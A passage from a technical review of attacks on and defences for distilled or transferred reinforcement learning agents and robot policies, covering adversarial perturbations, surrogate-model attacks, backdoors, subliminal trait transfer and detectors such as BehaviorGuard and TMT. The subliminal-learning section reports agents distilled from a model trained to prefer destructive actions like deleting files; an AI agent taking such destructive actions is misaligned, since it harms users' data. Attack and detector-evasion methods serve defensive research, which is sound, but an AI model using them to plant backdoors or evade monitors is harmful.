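loss = L_gap + β · ‖∂L_gap/∂s‖, with L_gap = −p^η · H(q)

Here p is the student's probability for the teacher's chosen action, and η is a constant between 0 and 1. H(q) is the entropy of the other actions' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, and is largest when they are equal. Suppose the student gives "close the gripper" 60%, "wait" 30% and "pull back" 10%. Changing the last two to 20% each raises H from 0.56 to 0.69 and widens the lead of "close the gripper" from 30 points to 40. The term with β penalises a loss that changes sharply with small changes in the state s. In the linear approximation, the method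 increases g(x) and shrinks w.

Each student learned from 100,000 recorded states from a teacher with no special protection. The attack in the table uses the student's gradients to adjust the pixels 10 times. In the last column, the attack can make 50 adjustments and change the pixels three times as much.

| Game | Ordinary DQN, no attack | Ordinary DQN, attacked | Student, no attack | Student, attacked | Student, stronger attack |
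|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 564 | 1,617 | 1,621 | 1,606 |
| Boxing | 71 | 5 | 74 | 82 | 78 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Road Runner | 45,534 | 0 | 29,252 | 32,076 | 30,622 |

The teachers also did badly under attack, scoring near zero in Freeway and Road Runner and the minimum in Pong. These students therefore did not inherit their teachers' extreme fragility, at least against these attacks. The protection may reduce normal performance, since the students scored below their teachers in Boxing and Road Runner when there was no attack.

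The results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because all the attacks used the student's own gradients and the training loss makes a closely related gradient small. When gradients are small, an attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation even though one exists, a problem called *gradient masking*. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that small gradients make attacks harder to compute, but argue that a wide gap between actions reduces masking. They did not try a perturbation designed on the teacher, which would need no gradients from the student. Comparing its effect on their student, an ordinary distilled student and an independently trained agent would test both for masking and for weaknesses inherited from the teacher.

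*Defensive distillation*, an older method for protecting image classifiers, was flawed because it masked gradients. The student trained at a high temperature and then ran at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 40 divides raw scores by 40, so a lead of 200 counts as 5, and training produces very large raw scores to compensate. At a temperature of 1, the losing class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also vanishes, so simple attacks stop working. Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence in 2017 by calculating their attack from the raw scores instead.

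*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) cites earlier work as evidence that students of ordinary teachers are not robust, and finds that students of attack-resistant teachers inherit some resistance. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) reports that distillation can lose this resistance, but that training the student to match the teacher's input gradients as well as its outputs preserves it. Both papers tested image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

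### Imitating a policy in order to attack it

An attacker can also use distillation, by training a student on someone else's agent and then using that student as a surrogate model. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tried this on reinforcement learning agents that balance a pole on a moving cart. They recorded 1,000 to 5,000 steps of an agent's behaviour, trained an imitation with DQfD, and designed small changes to the observations that altered the imitation's action. The table gives the share of steps in a 500-step episode at which the same change also altered the original agent's action:

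| Original agent's algorithm | 1,000 recorded steps | 2,500 recorded steps | 5,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1% | 16% | 35% |
| A2C | 4% | 30% | 31% |
| PPO | 15% | 23% | 35% |

The attack transferred better when the imitation was trained on more recordings, which suggests that similarity to the original matters. But the extra recordings may simply have made the imitation more competent. The experiment included no comparison with random noise or with an agent that learned the task independently, even though independently trained Atari agents already share many weaknesses. It also measured changes in the agent's actions rather than lost points.

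In another test, Behzadan and Hsu assumed that the attacker could force the agent to take the worst action at any moment, and they used the imitation to choose when. With an imitation trained on 5,000 recorded steps, forcing seven to nine actions per episode lowered the agent's score by about 490 points out of 500. An imitation can therefore help an attacker decide when to act, even if its adversarial examples transfer poorly.

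The attacker doesn't need to know in advance which algorithm trained the original agent. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), a classifier used a sequence of 200 actions to identify which of five algorithms had trained a pole-balancing agent. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The attacker could then use the result to choose a suitable way to imitate the agent. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes research on copying such agents as still limited.

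### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, the clearest evidence that harmless-looking outputs can pass on a trait. They instructed a language model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on the rest. The copy then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

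A shared starting point helps explain this. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small step Δ from the weights that both models started with. Its outputs then change by about JΔ, where J measures how strongly each output responds to each weight. A student that takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference in outputs moves by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two movements is

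Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student never moves against the teacher's direction, even if the outputs are unrelated to what the teacher learned. This guarantee holds only if both start from the same weights.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether subliminal learning lasts beyond one training step. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student began with the same initial weights and learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that also improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to chance (10%), although the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

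Subliminal learning occurs in language models, but not reliably. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Wolves appeared in 50% of one student's answers with the instructions used in training and 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% before training. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found one in a Llama model. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, though traits can also pass between different models when the training questions are varied.

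This mechanism should matter less for kickstarting and QDagger students, which usually start from their own random weights, than for agents built from a common pretrained model. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, fine-tuned a Llama model to prefer destructive actions such as deleting files. They then trained students on its plans for safe tasks, after discarding every plan that mentioned deletion. The table gives results on new tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary. In the last two columns, the agent could investigate before acting.

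| Agent | Destructive choice in a one-step plan | Destructive action first | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The two control students show that distillation alone explains part of the increase in one-step plans but little of the increase when agents can investigate. Chance also played a large part, since the three training runs behind the 35.5% figure gave 9%, 38% and 60%. Transfer from Llama to a Qwen model was weaker, with 25.5% destructive choices compared with Qwen's usual 16.2%. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans, so the mix of remaining tasks could itself reflect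 the teacher's preference. All these students learned by supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, so the results may not apply to reinforcement learning or full fine-tuning.

Dang and colleagues also gave a teacher a backdoor by training it to be destructive only when a trigger phrase appeared. Its students did not inherit the behaviour, which fits the expectation that a backdoor does not transfer if the trigger never appears in the student's training. However, the teacher had learned the behaviour only weakly, responding to the trigger in 18% to 64% of cases.

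## Defences, and what they cost in training time

Distillation removes some inherited weaknesses as a side effect. Other methods target these weaknesses directly, and a developer can use them before copying a model, during fine-tuning or while the finished agent is running. Most of these methods use up some of the time that transfer saved or lower the agent's normal performance.

### Checking and hardening the source

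The quickest precaution is to check that a downloaded file is the one its developers published. Whoever downloads the file can compute a short fingerprint of it, called a *hash*, and compare it with the published one. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check would catch an altered copy that someone uploaded under a similar name. It takes seconds and doesn't affect training or performance. But it fails if the publisher planted the backdoor, or if an attacker took over the publisher's account and replaced both the file and the hash. It also can't detect accidental weaknesses, since the genuine file contains them. Vyas and colleagues recommend tracking where models come from and verifying the training software, but did not test how many attacks this would stop.

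Developers can also harden a public encoder before building on it, usually by *adversarial training*, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. This tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier method that raised an image classifier's accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered its normal accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

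Their own method avoids most of this loss by combining three encoders. Two are public encoders hardened by adversarial training, and the third is trained only on the developer's own clean images. Each has its own classification layer, and the system weights their predictions by confidence. The third encoder is usually more confident on ordinary images, and the hardened ones are usually more confident on altered images. With public encoders pretrained on small photographs, average normal accuracy on those photographs hardly changed, going from 93.34% to 93.57%. On pictures of house numbers, it rose from 66.41% to 94.59%.

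Most of the gain on house numbers probably came from the third encoder, which had been trained on house numbers. The developer has to train this extra encoder, the work transfer was meant to avoid, and then run three encoders instead of one. Lei and colleagues say that a single round of hardening can protect many tasks, but these accuracy figures don't test that, because the hardening used the same images as the final task. They also tested only classifiers, and a policy that outputs a movement directly has no comparable measure of confidence.

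### Fine-tuning under attack

A developer can also expose the agent to attacks while it learns the target task. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, tested this on simulated walking robots. They first trained each policy on recorded expert data for 5 million updates, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The robot then practised by trial and error for 1 million steps. In a random share of episodes, the program distorted its motor commands:

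ã = a + δ ⊙ a

Here a is the list of commands, δ is a list of distortions, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If a knee's entry in δ is −0.5, the knee receives half the intended force. A search algorithm found harmful distortions in advance by trying them on the source policy. These attacks resemble failing motors rather than stickers in front of a camera, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial patches.

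In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert:

| Robot and condition | Recorded data only | From scratch, with attacks | Fine-tuned without attacks | Fine-tuned with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, normal | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 130.0 |
| Ant, attacked | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 |
| Hopper, normal | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, attacked | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 83.5 |
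| HalfCheetah, normal | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah, attacked | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 55.3 |

Under attack, the Ant, a four-legged robot, scored 91.6 when fine-tuned with attacks and 24.0 when trained from scratch. This gap mainly reflects better walking, not greater robustness, because the attack lowered both agents' scores by about 30% and the agent trained from scratch scored only 34.4 without an attack. Fine-tuning without attacks is a fairer comparison, because that agent started from the same policy as the one fine-tuned with attacks and walked about equally well. It scored 32.9 under attack.

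The effect on normal performance varied. The Hopper's score fell from 111.1 to 84.3, but most of this loss came from the fine-tuning itself, since the score also fell to 88.5 when the robot was fine-tuned without attacks. Ayabe and colleagues then raised the share of distorted episodes when the robot was doing well and lowered it when performance dropped. After 3 million steps, the Ant scored 130.8 normally and 118.5 under attack, and the Hopper scored 97.5 and 81.5. Fine-tuning took three times as long, however, and the Hopper's normal score fell to 75.0 before recovering.

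Fine-tuning reached a good score in fewer steps than training from scratch, but that count excludes the 5 million updates on recorded data and the resources used to produce the expert recordings.

### Adding one policy's defence to another

Adversarial fine-tuning normally has to be repeated for every new task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, found a way to avoid this for vision-language-action models. They recorded how adversarial fine-tuning had changed the image encoder of one policy, then added the same change to the encoder of another. If θ stands for the source encoder's weights before hardening and θᴿ for the weights afterwards, the *defence update* is

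Δ = θᴿ − θ

and the protected target encoder has the weights θ_T + Δ. Suppose hardening moves two source weights from (0.50, −0.20) to (0.56, −0.30). The update is (0.06, −0.10), and corresponding target weights of (0.47, −0.25) become (0.53, −0.35). The rest of the target policy stays the same and needs no further training.

This works only if weights in the same position do the same job in both encoders. Two encoders that started from different random weights may detect the same edge with different units, so an update copied from one to the other would change unrelated units. Zhang and colleagues therefore transferred updates only between encoders with the same design and initial weights. Defenders can reuse a defence across encoders that share initial weights, just as attackers can reuse a patch.

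They hardened two OpenVLA-OFT policies, one for the spatial tasks in the LIBERO simulator and one for the object tasks, with 50,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning each. They then protected the policies for the goal tasks and the long tasks. The attack put a patch in front of both of the robot's cameras. The table gives success rates over 500 attempts. "New patch" means that the attacker designed the patch on the protected policy itself:

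| Defence | Goal, no patch | Goal, old patch | Goal, new patch | Long, no patch | Long, old patch | Long, new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update | 93.0% | 87.2% | 72.6% | 90.2% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Average of spatial and object updates | 94.6% | 76.6% | 61.4% | 90.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Average, rescaled | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
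| Adversarial fine-tuning on the target | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

Averaging two updates worked less well than using the spatial update alone. The two updates point in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine c of 0.094, and averaging such vectors shortens them. If both have length r, their average has length

r · √((1 + c)/2)

With r = 10.6, this is 7.84, so the average update is 26% shorter than the originals. Zhang and colleagues stretched it back to 10.6, which raised success under attack by 18.8 percentage points on the goal tasks and 17.4 on the long ones. Stretching it further did harm. With the update at twice its original length, success under attack was 74.2% and 54.4%, and success without a patch fell to 86.4% and 76.8%.

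The new patches are the more important test. Zhang and colleagues designed the old ones on the unprotected policies, so they might fail simply because the weights have changed. An attacker who can work on the protected policy restores much of the attack's effect, especially on the long tasks. The defence still helps, since the policy's success rate on those tasks remains at 46.6% instead of 10.0%. If developers shared defence updates publicly, though, attackers could add them to the public model and prepare such patches in advance.

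A transferred defence also keeps the gaps of the original. With updates from policies hardened against one kind of patch, an older OpenVLA's success rate on the goal tasks rose from zero to 59.2% against that kind, but only to 2.0% against patches that disrupt the model's attention. When Zhang and colleagues used a source defence that covered both kinds, the success rates were 72.4% and 71.8%, respectively.

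The physical tests used an arm controlled by π0, with 100 attempts at each of four tasks. Printed patches lowered average success from 68.0% to 20.3%, and the rescaled update raised it to 45.8%, recovering about half of the loss. A single update raised it only to 27.5%, a much smaller gain than the simulator results suggested. No results were reported for the protected arm without a patch. In simulation, protection lowered π0's success without a patch from 81.0% to 75.8% on the long tasks.

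Adding the update takes almost no computation, but producing the two source updates took 100,000 steps, as many as hardening two targets directly. The method therefore saves training time only from the third target onwards, unless the hardened sources already exist. All of these policies learned by imitation.

### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can change the image features in a robot policy, but it can't change the readings of the robot's joint sensors. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* uses this to detect attacks during operation. From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the position of the camera, the program calculates which parts of the image should show the arm. It also scores how closely the features of each part of the image resemble those of an arm in clean recordings, and turns the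 scores into shares w that add up to 1. The mismatch is

D = √(Σₖ wₖ · dₖ²)

where dₖ is the distance from part k to the nearest part that should show the arm. If all the arm-like features are in the right place, D is 0. If a sticker eight squares away accounts for 30% of them, D is √(0.3 × 64), or about 4.4. When D exceeds a threshold, the program hides the most suspicious parts of the image from the encoder, a few at a time, until D is low enough.

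The detector caught 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean ones. If false alarms occurred independently, an OpenVLA attempt with 100 clean images would have about an 82% chance of at least one. The false alarms seem to do little harm, because OpenVLA's average success without a patch was 68% with or without the defence. The defence raised π0's success to 89% under the attack that had lowered it to 21%. In the physical test with the toy duck, it raised successes under attack from 5 to 16 out of 20, compared with 19 without a patch.

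The researchers also designed patches to evade the detector, but patches that kept D low did little more damage than random noise. They tried this with only one type of attack, on OpenVLA's spatial tasks. The method cannot detect a patch that hides the cup and leaves the arm's features intact, and nobody has tested it on patches made using an ancestor model that never controlled a robot. It also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the joint sensors, and a camera knocked out of position can trigger a false alarm.

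This defence needs no extra training, so it keeps the whole speed-up from transfer, but it requires a calibrated camera and about 1,000 clean images per group of tasks. After an alarm, the program has to run the encoder many more times before the robot can move, and the paper does not report how long this takes.

### Finding and removing backdoors

Many backdoor defences for reinforcement learning try to reconstruct the trigger. BIRD and SHINE, for example, search for a pattern that makes the agent lose reward, then fine-tune the agent to ignore it. If the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's moves, the defender can search for harmful sequences instead. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trains an opponent to minimise the suspect agent's reward, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to find such sequences and then avoid them during play. These searches can't distinguish a planted backdoor from an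 accidental flaw such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings, though a developer would want to find both. They may also miss a backdoor that doesn't lower the reward.

*Projection* cleans the agent's observations without changing its weights. The program collects clean observations, finds the directions in which they vary, and removes everything else from each new observation. For example, if the third number is 0 in every clean observation, the program resets it to 0 in each new one, which deletes any trigger hidden there. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies this to agents that manage mobile networks, and eight clean observations were enough for full recovery. But the paper assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the normal directions. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) used triggers that blend into ordinary Breakout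 frames, and found that cleaning the observations was not reliable. The network's internal activity still differed when the trigger appeared, so the paper proposes monitoring that activity instead.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the agent's action probabilities. For each step they compute

drift = ½ · Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its average and standard deviation in clean play. An action that normally has a probability of 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05, contributes 8 to the drift if its probability jumps to 0.45. After five steps in a row with high drift, the program replaces the agent's action half of the time with the most common action at the same point in clean runs.

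They compared several defences on Atari agents with planted backdoors. The times include 1,000 episodes of play, which take 14 minutes without a defence:

| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Space Invaders, no trigger | Space Invaders, trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 722 | 114 | 14 minutes |
| Retraining with PPO | 435 | 309 | 762 | 752 | – |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 626 | 653 | 1.3 hours |
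| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 880 | 952 | 6.8 hours |
| Projection | 212 | 221 | 282 | 429 | 2.2 hours |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 | 518 | 775 | 783 | 35 minutes |

Even SHINE's 6.8 hours are short compared with the week that a single DQN run can take, so these defences use little of the time that transfer saves. Projection reduced normal performance the most, cutting scores by more than half, and it made the agent run over five times more slowly. BehaviorGuard slowed play by about 18%.

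BIRD and SHINE did worse when the attacker kept the rewards looking normal during training. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, BIRD's score fell from 0.88 to 0.64 and SHINE's from 1.07 to 0.72. They also had trouble with a trigger that moved around the corners of the screen over four steps. Both failed almost completely against the edited-weights attack by Vyas and colleagues. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, agents treated with SHINE scored 20.9 after an ordinary backdoor attack but −20.4 after the edited-weights attack.

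BehaviorGuard worked well against the attacks with normal-looking rewards and moving triggers, but Yu and colleagues did not test it on edited weights or against an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift low. Its replacement actions depend on how long the game has been running, not on what is happening in it, so it may do badly in less predictable environments. The developer also has to recalibrate it whenever the policy or its opponents change.

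For robots, *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that learns what a policy's internal features normally look like and how they change from one layer to the next. The table compares it with a detector by Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, which monitors the model's uncertainty and hides the small part of the image that seems to cause it. Each cell gives the share of triggered attempts that the detector caught, followed by the share of normal attempts with a false alarm. The policy was OpenVLA-OFT, trained by imitation:

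| Effect of the backdoor | TMT, familiar tasks | TMT, new tasks | TrustVLA, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 0.6% | 100% / 0.6% |
| Pursues a different goal | 95% / 0.6% | 83% / 8.6% | 18% / 51% |
| Opens the gripper | 100% / 1.3% | 74% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

A robot that pursues the wrong goal is hard to detect because each movement looks normal. TMT's results on new tasks also depend on an earlier success, since it selects the layer to monitor after detecting the backdoor once on a familiar task. For the gripper backdoor, the alarm came an average of almost six decisions after the trigger, by which time the robot may have dropped the object. TrustVLA's low figures come from tests by a competing team, which may not have got the best performance from it.

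*TMT* also describes a way to remove a backdoor by distillation. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy acts as the teacher and controls two copies of the same scene, one with the trigger and one without. The student learns to choose the teacher's normal action in both. The success rate with the trigger in view rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and the normal success rate fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. But the defender has to know the trigger and be able to show the same scene with and without it, which is easy in a simulator once the trigger is known.

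### Whether training from scratch removes the risk

Training from random weights removes every accidental or planted weakness that came with the copied weights. It does not protect against compromised training software, a hostile practice opponent, or weaknesses that separately trained agents share. An attacker can exploit these shared weaknesses by training a surrogate model on the same task, so the developer would still need many of the same defences.

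The retrained Breakout agent from Yu and colleagues scored 435 without the trigger and 309 with it, possibly because retraining started from the backdoored weights. A small patch in the corner of the screen should hardly affect an agent that started from random weights and never trained with the trigger, so the result may not show that retraining from scratch fails to remove backdoors.

Training from scratch gives up the entire speed-up, while defending a copied model usually gives up much less of it. For the robot arm that needs 10 million steps from scratch and 4 million with a public source model, the speed-up is 2.5 times. It falls to 2.0 times if the copied model needs another 1 million steps of adversarial fine-tuning and the arm trained from scratch needs none. If both need it, the speed-up is 11/5, or 2.2 times. These figures assume that the defence leaves normal performance unchanged.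 If the arm's success rate falls from 82% to 78%, it no longer meets an 80% threshold, and the steps needed to reach the threshold again also count as training time for the defence.

Developers of agents built on language models or VLAs can rarely train from scratch. They could switch to a different pretrained model, which would make adversarial patches designed on the old one less likely to work. But the new model would have its own weaknesses, and if it is public, an attacker can study it too.
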